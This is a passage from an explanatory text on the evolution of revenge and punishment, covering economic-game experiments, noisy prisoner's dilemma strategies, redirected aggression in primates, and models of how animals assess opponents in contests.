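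Dellis and Spurrett also object that a ratio doesn't determine how much revenge is enough. Someone who would give up 1 dollar to make an enemy lose 10 should, by the same ratio, give up a million to make him lose ten million. Yet many legal traditions set a fixed amount, as in "an eye for an eye". Dellis and Spurrett consider the reply that such laws exist because people would otherwise go too far, but answer that monkeys, which have no laws, should then sometimes retaliate without limit.

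The anthropologists Colin Holbrook, Daniel Fessler and Matthew Gervais argue that anger can explain revenge without a separate revenge system. They agree that anger evolved to deter people who do harm, but they think it uses abilities that people have for other reasons, such as imagining what others think and protecting a reputation. McCullough and colleagues already say that anger drives revenge, so the two sides disagree mainly about how many mechanisms to count. Holbrook and his co-authors admit that new data won't settle this.

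Personality differences are harder for the account to explain. Twin studies attribute 30 to 40 percent of the variation in how vengeful people say they are to genetic differences. McCullough and colleagues suggest that much of this reflects differences in strength, since revenge is less dangerous for the strong. Sara Konrath and Irene Cheung reply that narcissists are quick to take revenge whether they are men or women, while very empathetic people rarely take it. They suggest that narcissists expect others to value them too highly and therefore keep feeling insulted. This explanation uses welfare tradeoff ratios, so it fits the account's description of how revenge works, but it doesn't explain how expecting too much would benefit anyone.

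### Punishment that the offender never hears about

What avengers want is easier to test than what revenge evolved for. A person who wants only to deter has no reason to punish in secret. Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014) therefore gave 111 young men in Zurich a chance to punish people who would never find out (*The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*).

Each man played with a bystander and a trustee. He and the bystander both entrusted 5 Swiss francs to the trustee, and the experimenters multiplied the money. The trustee returned nothing, a quarter or a half to one of them, while a computer decided what the other got back. The man then received another 5 francs and could spend any part of it to reduce the trustee's payment, which fell by 20 centimes for every 10 he spent. He played 54 of these games, each with different people.

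In some games the trustee would receive a message about the punishment. In others he wouldn't, and he couldn't work it out from his payment because he didn't know how much he had received at the start or how much the computer had returned. There were also games in which the computer made all the decisions, so the trustee was not to blame for a low return.

The table shows in which games each motive would lead people to punish low returns more than fair ones.

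| Motive | Trustee decides and will hear of it | Trustee decides and won't hear of it | Computer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterring the trustee | Yes | No | No |
| Making the trustee suffer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Envy, spite or dislike of inequality | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Even in secret, the men spent more on punishing trustees who had returned nothing than on punishing fair ones (Cohen's d = 0.74, where 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one). They also spent more on secret punishment when the trustee had chosen the return than when the computer had (d = 0.63), so envy or a dislike of inequality can't be the whole explanation. But they punished most heavily when the trustee would hear about it. They may have wanted to teach him a lesson, but Crockett and colleagues point out that they may also have wanted to hurt his feelings.

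The men themselves said they punished more for deterrence than for retribution, rating the two motives 3.06 and 1.75 on a five-point scale. Those who said they wanted to deter did spend more when the trustee would find out, but the men's retribution ratings were unrelated to how much they punished in secret. Either they didn't know their motive or they didn't like to admit it.

This is the best evidence here for a revenge drive. The experiment rules out the idea that people punish only to change the offender's behaviour, whether for their own sake or for the group's. It doesn't count against deterrence as the function of the drive, because someone who reliably wants offenders to suffer will deter people in ordinary life, where offenders usually find out they have been punished. It doesn't rule out the group account either. Crockett and colleagues note that in most evolutionary models of group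 cooperation, punishment works by leaving freeloaders with fewer offspring, which can happen without the freeloaders knowing they were punished.

### Punishing someone who wronged a stranger

The men also punished trustees who had cheated the bystander, though less heavily. On the group account, this is the clearest sign that people care about the rules themselves. Krasnow and colleagues explain it more selfishly, arguing that someone who mistreats a stranger in front of you may well mistreat you next, so it makes sense to show him early that you will retaliate.

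Their first study had 119 participants, mostly students. One player, the dictator, divided 10 dollars between himself and a recipient. A third player, the punisher, could spend up to 5 dollars to reduce what the dictator had kept, by 20 percent for each dollar. Dictators also made a series of choices between a sum for themselves and 20 dollars for another player, which directly measured their welfare tradeoff ratio toward that player. A dictator who gave up 10 dollars so that the other player got 20, but would not give up 12, valued the other player's money at between 0.5 and 0.6 of his own. The average ratio was 0.22 toward recipients and 0.23 toward punishers.

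Dictators who gave less to the recipient also placed less value on the punisher (correlation 0.43), so how they treated one stranger was a fair guide to how they would treat another. Punishers judged how much a dictator valued them by how much he gave the recipient, and the less they thought he valued them, the more they punished him.

The second study, with 395 people online, tested the two explanations against each other. Dictators could give each of several players either 10 or 50 cents out of a dollar. Some punishers knew only how the dictator had treated other people, and they punished him when he had been mean. Others knew how he had treated both another player and themselves. If people punish to protect the rules, this second group should still have punished him for being mean to the other player. If people use his meanness to others as a clue to how he will treat them, it should not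 have affected this group's punishment, because they already knew how he had treated them.

Punishment depended strongly on how the dictator had treated the punisher. How he had treated the other player had an effect one seventh as large, too small to distinguish from chance. This group had only about a hundred people, so the study could have missed a weak concern for strangers. Still, the result counts against the group account, which predicted that both kinds of meanness would matter. It also counts against the idea that people punish to advertise their fairness, because punishing a dictator who had treated them well and someone else badly would have been a very good way to do that.

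The same reasoning could explain why the men in Zurich punished trustees who had cheated the bystander. In those games the computer decided what the man himself got back, so his only evidence of how the trustee would have treated him was how the trustee had treated the bystander.

But this doesn't show that people have a specialised system for raising others' ratios. Someone who simply returned harm for harm would also punish a dictator who had been mean to him and ignore meanness to others. Simple reciprocity doesn't explain, though, why the punishers who had no information about their own treatment punished at all. Krasnow and colleagues can explain this. They also predicted in advance which information would provoke the drive, unlike most people who say that it misfires in one-off games.

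### Revenge outside the laboratory

In all these games, punishment is immediate and consists of taking money from someone who took money. Outside the laboratory, people can wait and can choose a different kind of harm. A worker whose colleague has taken credit for her idea might leave him off a guest list months later.

If people often take revenge like this, it is a problem for the idea that revenge teaches the offender a lesson, because he has to connect the retaliation with what he did. The colleague may not notice that he has been punished, or may take it for bad manners or an unprovoked insult. The group account has the same problem, since people can't learn a rule from a punishment they can't link to an offence. The delay is less of a problem if the lesson is for onlookers and the avenger tells them what she did and why. It is no problem for the motive found in the Zurich experiment,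 because someone who wants the offender to suffer has good reason to wait for a safe opportunity and to hurt him where he is vulnerable.

### Twelve chances to punish

Most people in these experiments had only a few ways to respond, and it is hard to tell from one game why someone punished. Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani (2026), in *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment*, had 2,010 people in Britain and the United States play six games each, and looked at the pattern of their choices across the games.

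Participants played six games. In each, another player either stole 20 pence or did nothing, and participants decided in advance how they would respond to each possibility, making twelve decisions in all. They could usually pay 10 pence to take 30 from the other player. Three of the games differed in whether the theft left the thief poorer than the participant, equally well off or richer. In a fourth, a computer decided whether the theft took place. In a fifth, paying 10 pence took only 10 from the other player, so it didn't change the gap between them. In the sixth, the thief stole from a third person.

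Each motive implies a different pattern across the twelve decisions. These are the numbers of people, in the two countries combined, whose decisions matched a pattern exactly.

| Pattern | What they punished | People |
|---|---|---|
| Never punish | Nothing | 873 |
| Egalitarian | Thefts where the fine made everyone's payoffs more equal | 136 |
| Avoiding disadvantage | Only the theft that left the thief richer than them | 129 |
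| Enforcing a norm | Thefts that a person chose to commit, against anyone | 24 |
| Deterrent | Thefts that a person chose to commit against them | 15 |
| Revenge | All thefts against them, even if the computer chose | 11 |
| Getting ahead of others | Anyone, if the fine improved their relative position or gave them a lead | 6 |
| No exact match | Various | 816 |

The most common response was never to punish, chosen by 42 percent of people in Britain and 45 percent in the United States. Most of those who punished for a recognisable reason were evening out the money.

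The numbers for revenge and deterrence look more decisive than they are because the labels are misleading. Most people would not call it revenge to fine a player for a theft that a computer chose. Someone with a revenge drive would be angry with a real thief but not with an innocent beneficiary, so his choices would match the deterrent pattern. In one-off games like these, wanting to deter and wanting to get even lead to the same choices.

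Matching all twelve decisions is also a strict test. If people make mistakes on 5 percent of their decisions, only 54 percent of those following a pattern will match it perfectly. But correcting for this would raise the deterrent and revenge groups to only about 2.4 percent of participants combined. Claessens and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that allowed for mistakes. Never punishing was still the most common strategy, followed by the egalitarian one, and then by enforcing a norm and seeking a lead. Some of the people who matched no pattern punished every theft in every game, which could reflect anger, respect for rules or both.

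The results don't favour any of the accounts in this section. The group account requires many people to punish on behalf of others, and few did so consistently. Raihani and Bshary's suggestion that punishers benefit by leaving a rival worse off gets some support, but people mostly wanted to catch up with the thief rather than overtake him. If one-off games set off the revenge drive by mistake, they did so in far fewer people than the early experiments suggested.

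There are reasons not to read too much into the large number who never punished. Of them, 72 percent said they would have reduced someone's payment if it had been free, although few participants overall agreed with that statement. More than a third of all participants doubted that their decisions affected real people. The amounts stolen were also tiny.

The thefts may even have been the wrong kind to provoke revenge. The thief gained the same 20 pence that the victim lost, so the theft showed only that his welfare tradeoff ratio was below 1. The dictators in Krasnow's study valued a stranger's welfare at about 0.22 of their own, so a participant would have expected nothing better from an anonymous stranger and had little reason to feel insulted. But people may not reason so strictly, because the punishers in that study did draw conclusions from one-for-one transfers.

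Researchers could test this by keeping the victim's loss at 20 pence and changing what the thief gains. A thief who destroys 20 pence of someone's money to gain 5 has a ratio below a quarter, so his victim should be angrier with him than with a thief who gains the full 20. If people punish because they dislike having less than others, they should instead punish the thief who gained more.

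## The cost of retaliating against the wrong target

Players in the laboratory games knew who had taken their money, and in the six-game study they also knew when a computer had decided the theft. A herder who finds a goat missing often has to guess who took it.

A herder who retaliates can make two kinds of factual mistake. He may blame the wrong man, perhaps because the tracks led past a neighbour's hut, or he may mistake an accident for an attack, as when the neighbour's dog slips its rope and scatters the herd. Better information would prevent both errors. But a herder who knows exactly who stole his goat may still beat the thief's brother on purpose, because the brother is smaller or easier to find. This can sometimes deter the thief.

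### How sure an avenger has to be

A simple illustrative rule shows how much certainty retaliation requires. Let D be what the herder gains from deterrence if the man he beats is guilty, c what he loses in any fight, and w what he loses in addition if the man is innocent. If the probability of guilt is q, a beating brings him on average

qD − (1 − q)w − c,

which is more than zero when

q > (c + w)/(D + w).

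Suppose a victim gains D = 10 by retaliating against the guilty man, loses c = 2 by retaliating against anyone, and loses a further w if the target is innocent. If w is 0, he gains on average by retaliating whenever the probability of guilt exceeds 0.2, which includes cases where the target is probably innocent. The threshold rises to 0.5 if w is 6 and to 0.8 if w is 30.

Only losses that depend on the man's innocence belong in w. If he is innocent, his family may be more willing to hit back on his behalf, and onlookers may decide that the herder is dangerous to live near. If a neighbour would stop lending his bull after any beating, deserved or not, that loss belongs in c. When c is greater than D, the threshold is above 1, and the herder should hold back even if he is certain he has the right man.

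Asking around is most useful to a herder who is undecided. With w at 6 and a probability of guilt of 0.5, he averages zero whether he beats the suspect or stays at home. If he learned the truth first, he would gain 8 from beating a guilty man and lose nothing by sparing an innocent one, so he would average 4. If he were already 90 percent sure, learning the truth would add only 0.8 to his average. A temper that lets him wait a day or two therefore helps him when the evidence is unclear.

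Retaliating against the wrong target also weakens deterrence. A thief who gains 2 from a goat and loses 4 in a beating still benefits on average from stealing if the herder picks the right man less than half the time. And a neighbour who expects a beating for every missing goat, whoever took it, has little reason to leave the goats alone.

For accidents, q is the probability that the neighbour meant the harm, which is hard to judge when the herder sees only the scattered herd.

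### One mistake between two tit-for-tat players

The rule above covers a single decision, but neighbours who meet every day also respond to each other's retaliation, so a single error can keep doing damage. Game theorists study this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two herders each decide every night whether to guard both herds (cooperate) or sleep (defect). If both guard, each gets 3 points, and if both sleep, each gets 1. If only one guards, he gets 0 and the sleeper gets 5. On any one night, each man does better by sleeping, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both guard than if both sleep.

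A tit-for-tat player cooperates on the first move and then copies whatever the partner did last. The strategy won two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reran the second one 25,000 times with the surviving code of its 63 entries, and tit-for-tat won 63 percent of the reruns.

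Neither tournament allowed for mistakes. Suppose two tit-for-tat herders have always guarded, and one dozes off by accident. The next night he guards again, but his partner sleeps in return. The night after that, he sleeps because his partner did. They keep taking turns retaliating, and each averages 2.5 instead of 3. A second mistake can end the quarrel if the man about to retaliate guards instead, or leave both men sleeping every night if the man about to guard sleeps.

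Their long-run average is 2.25. Each herder's move copies his partner's move of the night before, which copied his own of the night before that. The game therefore consists of two separate chains of copied moves, which pass back and forth between the two men. A chain stays on guarding or sleeping until a mistake switches it, and the next mistake switches it back, so in the long run it spends half its time on each. On any given night the two men's moves belong to different chains, and the four possible combinations are equally common:

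(3 + 5 + 0 + 1)/4 = 2.25.

This result doesn't depend on the error rate, so rarer mistakes only delay the damage. If 1 percent of moves go wrong, the share of cooperative moves falls from 100 to 57 percent by about the hundredth night. If 0.1 percent go wrong, the same fall takes about a thousand nights. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) reports a similarly abrupt change among fixed rules that respond only to a partner's last move. Repeated meetings strongly favour cooperation when nobody errs, but this advantage disappears as soon as errors are possible.

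When Knight and colleagues added a 1 percent error rate to Axelrod's tournament, average cooperation fell from 75 to 65 percent and tit-for-tat lost its lead. Otto Borufsen's entry, which mostly plays tit-for-tat but can break out of alternating or mutual defection, finished tenth, ahead of tit-for-tat. However, the new winner cooperated 61 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for tit-for-tat, so a tolerant strategy was not the best one against those opponents. Knight and colleagues note that the test is a little unfair, since the entrants would probably have planned for mistakes if the rules had included them.

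### Forgiving one defection in three

A tit-for-tat player could avoid these quarrels by sometimes forgiving a defection. Tit-for-two-tats, for example, retaliates only after two defections in a row. But a partner who defects every second round never provokes it, and averages 4 points a round by alternating between 5 and 3. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) explains that generous tit-for-tat avoids this problem by forgiving at random, so a partner can't predict which defections it will forgive.

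How often can a generous player forgive without inviting abuse? Let g be the probability that he overlooks a defection. A partner who sleeps for one night and then goes back to guarding gains 2 that night, because he gets 5 instead of 3. The next night the generous player retaliates with probability 1 − g, and the partner then gets 0 instead of 3. Cheating once does not benefit him if

3(1 − g) ≥ 2, or g ≤ 1/3.

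A partner who sleeps every night averages 5g + (1 − g), or 1 + 4g, which is at most 3 as long as g is no more than one half. A single defection is more tempting, so it sets the limit, and a generous player can forgive at most one defection in three. He can forgive more when the temptation is smaller. If sleeping while the other man guards brought 4 instead of 5, the limit would be two in three.

Forgiving a third of defections is enough to stop the long quarrels. Each defection then provokes another with probability two thirds, so an accidental one leads to two more on average before cooperation resumes. With a 1 percent error rate, two generous players average 2.97 points per round.

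Forgiving can still leave a player worse off. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* examines games in which partners take turns and sometimes err. Two tit-for-tat players each earn a total of 104.5, while two Forgivers, who retaliate once and then try to make peace, each earn 174.8. But against someone who always defects, a tit-for-tat player ends with 5.1 and a Forgiver with −36.1, so forgiving strategies need enough partners who are willing to cooperate. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* finds that when partners take turns and make mistakes, players who remember only the last round can sustain stable cooperation only by forgiving at random, with a probability that depends on the payoffs and the error rate.

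People also blame the wrong partner. A herder whose neighbour slept on watch may take it out on the next man he works with. *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity* (Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues, 2018) found that when behaviour spills over like this from one relationship into another, cooperation is harder to sustain and players have to forgive more.

### Accepting a deserved blow

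The herder who dozed off knows he was in the wrong, and he could use that knowledge. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compares generosity with two other remedies, one of which is contrition. A contrite tit-for-tat player who defects by mistake accepts his partner's retaliation without hitting back. If the herder sleeps by accident, his partner sleeps the next night, and on the third night both guard again. Over the first two nights, each man gets 5 once and 0 once, for a total of 5 instead of the 6 he would have had if both had guarded.

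The other remedy is to play win-stay, lose-shift, which Wu and Axelrod call Pavlov. A player repeats his last move if it earned 5 or 3 and switches if it earned 1 or 0. After one man's mistake, both sleep for a night and then return to guarding. The table gives approximate long-run averages for these strategies with the payoffs above. It also includes a grim player, who cooperates until his partner first defects and never cooperates again. The right-hand column ignores mistakes.

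| Strategy | Two such players, 1 percent errors | A constant defector against it |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 | 1.00 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 2.97 | 2.33 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 2.98 | 1.00 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.95 | 3.00 |
| Grim | 1.03 | 1.00 |

Contrite players recover from mistakes at least as well as generous ones and give a constant defector no more than tit-for-tat players do. Wu and Axelrod concluded that generosity works very well against players who have not adapted to mistakes, and contrition works even better against those who have. They found that Pavlov was not robust. With these payoffs, a constant defector averages as much against a Pavlov player as a cooperator would.

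But contrition works only if the man who caused the harm knows that he did. Suppose a man guarded all night, but his partner wrongly believes that he slept. The partner retaliates, believing this is justified. The innocent man sees an unprovoked defection and retaliates, and the two are back to taking turns retaliating, as in ordinary tit-for-tat. So contrition can repair an accident but not a false accusation. Generosity can repair both because it doesn't depend on who was at fault.

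The kind of error also affects whether punishment helps when people rely on reputations. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (2025) compares people who fail to help by accident with observers who mistake a refusal for help. With either error, helping must bring more benefit for cooperation to last. Costly punishment is useful when observers mistake refusals for help, but not when people fail to help by accident.

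### Why grudges lose out

If 1 percent of moves go wrong, two grim players make their first mistake after about 50 nights and never cooperate again except by accident. Dal Bó and Pujals (2018) proved in *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation* that no unforgiving strategy is robust. A robust strategy can repel any invasion up to some fixed size, whatever mixture of other strategies the invaders use, even when players are extremely patient and mistakes extremely rare.

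The reason is easiest to see with constant defection. Suppose a few tit-for-tat players join a population of constant defectors and each pair meets for 20 nights. A newcomer who meets a defector loses 1 on the first night and then scores the same as the defectors. Two newcomers who meet each get 3 a night, while two defectors each get 1. The newcomers do better on average if they make up more than about 3 percent of the population. If each pair meets for 200 nights, a quarter of 1 percent is enough. As relationships get longer, the first night's loss matters less and the share of newcomers needed falls towards zero. Grim players become constant defectors after their first mistake, so players who try to make peace after a mistake can spread among them for the same reason.

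Dal Bó and Pujals also showed that win-stay, lose-shift is robust in their sense, so at least one strategy meets the standard. But they note that experiments on repeated games have given little support to the idea that people use it. The proof covers long relationships with rare mistakes, so a grudge may still be sensible between people who will meet only a few times.

Mistakes, like occasional confusion about who owns a territory, have the useful effect of keeping the willingness to retaliate under selection, though that selection may be too weak to preserve it. In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, Nowak (2026) simulated the evolution of strategies that depend on the last one or two rounds, with a small chance of error on every move. The simulations generally found strategies that cooperate and correct mistakes, provided that the population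 was large and new strategies appeared fairly often. A population of 1,000 could stay cooperative nearly all the time, even in games where helping lowered the helper's payoff by almost as much as it raised the recipient's. Populations of 100 kept falling back into defection, typically because reciprocators had drifted into being so lenient that defectors could exploit them. In the larger populations, a steady supply of new strategies slowed this drift.

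### Attacks on relatives and bystanders

Monkeys that have just lost a fight often attack a third animal that had nothing to do with it. Biologists call this redirected aggression. Filippo Aureli and colleagues suggested in 1992 that these attacks, which look like mistakes, might be a kind of revenge in Japanese macaques, because the losers tended to attack the aggressor's relatives.

Tiddi, Polizzi di Sorrentino and colleagues (2017), in *Acquisition and functional consequences of social knowledge in macaques*, measured how often victims of aggression attacked a third monkey, using records of more than 15,000 aggressive episodes among 57 Japanese macaques at the Rome zoo. They compared each episode with the same point in a different observation session to estimate how often victims would have attacked anyway. Victims attacked a third monkey in 13.8 percent of cases after receiving aggression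 and in 9.3 percent at the comparison points, so about a third of the attacks that followed aggression were responses to it.

The victims retaliated against the aggressor's relatives more often than chance would predict, and also against unrelated monkeys that spent a lot of time with the aggressor. Once Tiddi and colleagues accounted for time spent together, kinship made no further difference. The macaques evidently judge who is close to the aggressor by how much time they spend together, so they sometimes attack one of the aggressor's friends when a relative would have been a better target.

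An aggressor's relative can be a better target than its friend, because harm to a relative also lowers the aggressor's fitness. A bite that lowers a daughter's fitness by 4 lowers her mother's by 2, since they share half their genes. For a small monkey, the daughter may also be much safer to attack than the mother. Suppose a victim that bites the aggressor deters attacks worth 10 but loses 8 in the fight, while one that bites her daughter deters attacks worth only 5 but loses 1. The victim then gains 2 by biting the aggressor and 4 by biting the daughter. The decision rule for a suspect doesn't cover this case, because the avenger knows the target is innocent. A substitute is worth attacking when doing so deters attacks worth more than c + w.

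Tiddi and colleagues found that redirecting aggression did not make the original aggressor less likely to attack again during the same session, and that it made attacks by other monkeys more likely. Over the year, however, a macaque was less aggressive towards group members that often redirected onto its relatives. Redirecting onto its friends had no reliable effect.

This is what the theory predicts, but the evidence is correlational. Tiddi and colleagues argue that if frequent attacks had caused the redirection, victims would have redirected most against their worst aggressors, which is the opposite of what they saw. They controlled for rank, age and sex, but a trait such as boldness could still make a monkey both readier to redirect and a less appealing target. The contrast between relatives and friends is weaker than it sounds, because the estimated effect for friends was in the same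 direction and about a third as large.

Schino (2014), in *Redirected aggression in mandrills*, found that victims sometimes hit back at the aggressor and sometimes attacked its relatives, but only attacks on relatives made the aggressor less likely to attack again. The benefit was immediate, unlike in the macaques, and it is still unclear why the two species differ. The evidence for deterrence therefore comes from a few studies with consistent results on attacks against relatives but not on when the benefit appears.

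Other explanations don't involve revenge. According to *Within-group behavioural consequences of between-group conflict*, a victim may attack a bystander to distract the aggressor and avoid the further losses that tend to follow a first defeat. Any bystander would serve as a distraction, so the preference for the aggressor's associates suggests that this isn't the full explanation, although relatives may simply be standing closer.

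Bystanders have reason to placate a victim, who may attack them next. *Self-Protective Function of Post-Conflict Bystander Affiliation in Mandrills* reports that the mandrills most at risk of these redirected attacks were the ones that made friendly contact with victims. On average, the contact came 50 seconds after the fight and redirected attacks came after 121 seconds. The attacks were less common when a bystander had made contact.

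An attack on a substitute is most likely to deter the original aggressor when he loses something by it and can connect it with what he did. Beating a thief's brother may meet both conditions, unlike beating whoever happens to be near. *Optimizing the social utility of judicial punishment* describes how female vervet monkeys that lose food to another monkey seek out and attack her relatives, and several human justice systems have penalized families for a relative's crime. Such penalties may restrain the criminal, but they also give the innocent relatives a grievance.

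### When it pays to refuse excuses

So far the herder has treated the probability of guilt as fixed. But if he accepts excuses, more people will offer false ones. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* (Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues, 2026) models this effect. In the model, people first have a chance to contribute to a common task, and others then decide whether to trust them.

In a hypothetical village, people meet to repair the well. A healthy villager who turns up loses 0.5 and brings the others 0.75. One villager in five is ill and would lose 2 by turning up. A healthy villager who stays at home passes as ill a quarter of the time. Later, a neighbour decides whether to do each villager a favour, which takes 1 from the neighbour and gives the villager 2. If the villager repays it, he gives up 1 and the neighbour gets 2. The neighbour should therefore help only villagers who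 are at least 50 percent likely to repay.

Villagers differ in patience, meaning how much they value the next round compared with this one. A villager repays a favour if he values the next round at least half as much as this one, because he gives up 1 now to receive 2 later. If the neighbours are lenient and trust anyone who seems to have been ill, a healthy villager who stays at home saves 0.5 but has a three-in-four chance of losing a favour worth 2 in the next round. He therefore shirks if he values the next round less than a third as much as this one. If the neighbours are strict and trust only those who turned up, he is certain to lose the favour, so he shirks only if he values the next round less than a quarter as much as this one.

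In a patient village, 70 percent of people might be patient enough to repay favours and 15 percent impatient enough to shirk if their neighbours are lenient. The people with an apparent excuse are then the 20 percent who are ill and the 3 percent who pretend to be. Of these people, 61 percent would repay favours, so the neighbours are right to be lenient.

Suppose that in a less patient village only 55 percent would repay and 30 percent would shirk. The pretenders then make up 6 percent of the village, and only 42 percent of the people with an apparent excuse would repay. Neighbours would lose by trusting them, so leniency fails. Strictness can still work. If 20 percent shirk under strict neighbours and 35 percent are patient enough to turn up even when ill, 72 percent of those who turn up would repay.

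The drawback of a strict rule is that sick people work. A sick man who turns up loses 2 to bring others 0.75, and in the less patient village 7 percent of villagers do this on any given repair day. Lie-Panis and colleagues describe a trade-off between efficiency and robustness, in which strict rules waste effort but sustain cooperation where lenient rules would fail. When patience is very low, even the people who turn up can't be relied on, and neither rule works.

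Refusing excuses is therefore advantageous when they are easy to fake and when the people offering them care little about the future. Lie-Panis and colleagues expect more allowance for a visible injury than for stress, and more for family and friends than for strangers. They also expect stricter rules in societies that face disease, scarcity or war, where people have less reason to invest in a reputation. These predictions come from a model with no data of its own. The model identifies states that would be stable, but does not show that evolution or custom would lead to them.

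A herder could apply the same reasoning to the neighbour whose dog scattered his goats. He can believe a man he has shared a pasture with for years, but if he believes every passing stranger, strangers will soon become careless with their dogs. The comparison is imperfect, because people in the model respond to an offence only by withholding trust, and a sick villager who loses his neighbours' trust doesn't retaliate. A man who is beaten for an accident may well hit back. The harm this does to the herder belongs in w, and the larger it is, the more often he should accept an excuse that he can't check.

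## Judging an opponent's strength and giving way

A man beaten for something he did by accident may want to hit back, but whether that would do him any good depends on whether he can win. The contest models so far have mostly left this out. The two animals in the Hawk-Dove game, for example, are equally strong, which real opponents seldom are. Biologists call the ability to win an all-out fight resource-holding potential. It depends on size and weapons, and sometimes on circumstances, such as which of two fighting insects has the better posture.

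### When giving way is the better choice

Maynard Smith and Parker adapted the Hawk-Dove game to a larger and a smaller animal. Let the prize be worth V, let an injury take away D, and let p be the smaller animal's chance of winning an all-out fight. If the larger animal is certain to fight, the smaller one gets nothing by leaving, and by fighting it averages

pV − (1 − p)D.

It does better to leave when

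p < D/(V + D).

If an injury takes away 4, the threshold depends on the prize as follows:

| Value of the prize | Leave if the chance of winning is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80 percent |
| 2 | 67 percent |
| 4 | 50 percent |
| 8 | 33 percent |
| 16 | 20 percent |

Suppose the larger animal wins four fights out of five, the prize is worth 2, and losing a fight counts as −4. The smaller animal would average −2.8 by fighting, and the larger one would average 0.8. The larger animal is therefore willing to fight, and the smaller one can tell, so it leaves and the larger one gets the prize uninjured. If the prize were worth 20, the smaller animal would average 0.8 by fighting, and both would attack.

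The same rule applies to revenge, where the benefit of winning is preventing future attacks. If beating a thief would prevent thefts worth 8 to a herder, and losing would mean an injury that takes away 4, the herder should let off any thief he has less than a one-in-three chance of beating.

The opposite rule, under which the larger animal gives way, can also be stable. If the larger animal wins only 60 percent of fights over a prize worth 2, it averages −0.4 against a smaller one that is certain to fight, so it does better to leave. Maynard Smith and Parker called this rule paradoxical and thought it unlikely in nature. It is stable only if injuries are serious and size is a poor guide to who would win. In their simplest model, the animals must also be certain which of them is larger.

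They then let animals misjudge their opponent's size a third of the time. If the larger animal always wins, the paradoxical rule is no longer stable. The ordinary rule, attacking opponents that look smaller and only displaying to those that look larger, is stable whether an injury takes away a fifth of the prize's value or eighteen times as much. Fights still break out when both animals think they are larger, or when they look equal. If an injury takes away twice what the prize is worth, animals should attack equal-looking opponents one time in five.

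### Learning an opponent's strength by fighting

Two rams of similar size may not know which is stronger until they have butted heads. Maynard Smith and Parker modelled such a contest as a series of rounds for a prize worth 10. The first loss takes 1 from the loser, and later losses take 2, 4, 8 and 16. If the stronger ram wins every round, the loser of the first round should leave at once. If the stronger ram wins 90 percent of rounds, a ram should leave after its second loss, and if the stronger ram wins 70 to 80 percent, after its third. When the rams are equal, a ram learns nothing from losing a round. In the stable population, 28 percent then leave after one loss and the rest hold on until they have lost four rounds, which takes 15 from them in total, more than the prize is worth.

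Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar developed the idea in their sequential assessment model of 1983. Suppose two fish push against each other, and each push gives each fish an estimate of their difference in strength. The estimates are right on average, but a typical one is off by 2 units. Averaging four estimates reduces the typical error to 1, and averaging sixteen reduces it to 0.5. An unfavorable average after many pushes is therefore much stronger evidence that a fish is the weaker one than a single unfavorable estimate is.

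In the model, a fish leaves when its average falls below a threshold, which rises as the fight goes on. Selection sets the threshold, and a more valuable prize lowers it because the fish should then persist longer. For example, a fish might leave when its average is more than one and a half times the typical error below zero.

| Pushes so far | Typical error of the average | Leave if the average is below |
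|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −3 |
| 4 | 1 | −1.5 |
| 9 | 0.67 | −1 |
| 16 | 0.5 | −0.75 |

A fish whose readings were exactly right would leave after the first push if it was weaker by 4, after the third if it was weaker by 2, and after the tenth if it was weaker by 1. Errors in the readings make real fights shorter or longer than this, and occasionally make the stronger fish leave.

The model therefore predicts that fights last longest between well-matched opponents. Dangerous tactics should also be more common in these fights, since opponents start with low-risk displays and escalate only if those don't settle the contest. Enquist and Jakobsson (1986), in *Decision Making and Assessment in the Fighting Behaviour of Nannacara anomala*, tested both predictions on a cichlid fish, using pairs that clearly differed in weight. The smaller the difference, the longer the fish fought and the more likely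 they were to escalate from tail beating to mouth wrestling. Zebrafish behaved similarly in *Zebrafish aggression on the sub-second time scale*. The larger fish won 20 of the 25 fights that had a clear winner. Among fights with a phase in which both fish took part equally, fights tended to be shorter the more the fish differed in size (correlation −0.47).

### Animals that judge only themselves

These results don't prove that animals compare themselves with their opponents. If each fish held out for as many minutes as it weighs in grams, a fight between a 4-gram fish and a 10-gram fish would end after four minutes, and one between a 9-gram fish and a 10-gram fish would end after nine. Well-matched fish would fight for longer, although neither had assessed the other. *The Association Between Play Fighting and Information Gathering during Subsequent Contests*, a study of pigs, credits Taylor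 and Elwood with showing that researchers had been wrong to treat this pattern as proof of comparison.

Taylor and Elwood addressed this problem by examining the winner's and the loser's strength separately. If the 9-gram fish judges only its own strength, it will last nine minutes against a 20-gram opponent too, but if it compares itself with its opponent, it will leave sooner. *Modelling animal contests based on spatio-temporal dynamics* points out that two 10-gram fish should also fight longer than two 4-gram fish if each judges only itself, but not if they compare themselves with each other.

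In zebrafish, fights were shorter when the larger fish was bigger, and the smaller fish's size made no detectable difference. That is hard to explain if the loser considers only its own strength (pure self-assessment). The loser may be judging its opponent, or it may have its own limit and reach it faster against an opponent that hits harder. Damselflies fit pure self-assessment better. According to American Scientist's *Animal Contests as Evolutionary Games*, the male with smaller fat reserves gave up in more than 90 percent of duels, yet the biologist James Marden did not find that unequal duels were shorter.

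Massote, Palaoro and colleagues (2025) pooled results from 36 species in *Do lifetime contest costs affect the evolution of assessment strategies?* In the 22 species that fight with weapons, fights generally lasted longer when the loser was stronger, and the winner's strength had no consistent effect, which suggests that these animals judge only their own strength. The researchers had expected them to compare themselves with their opponents, because animals with weapons would lose most by fighting on when outmatched. Of the 14 species that fight without weapons, five seemed to compare, five seemed to judge only themselves, and four fitted neither pattern.

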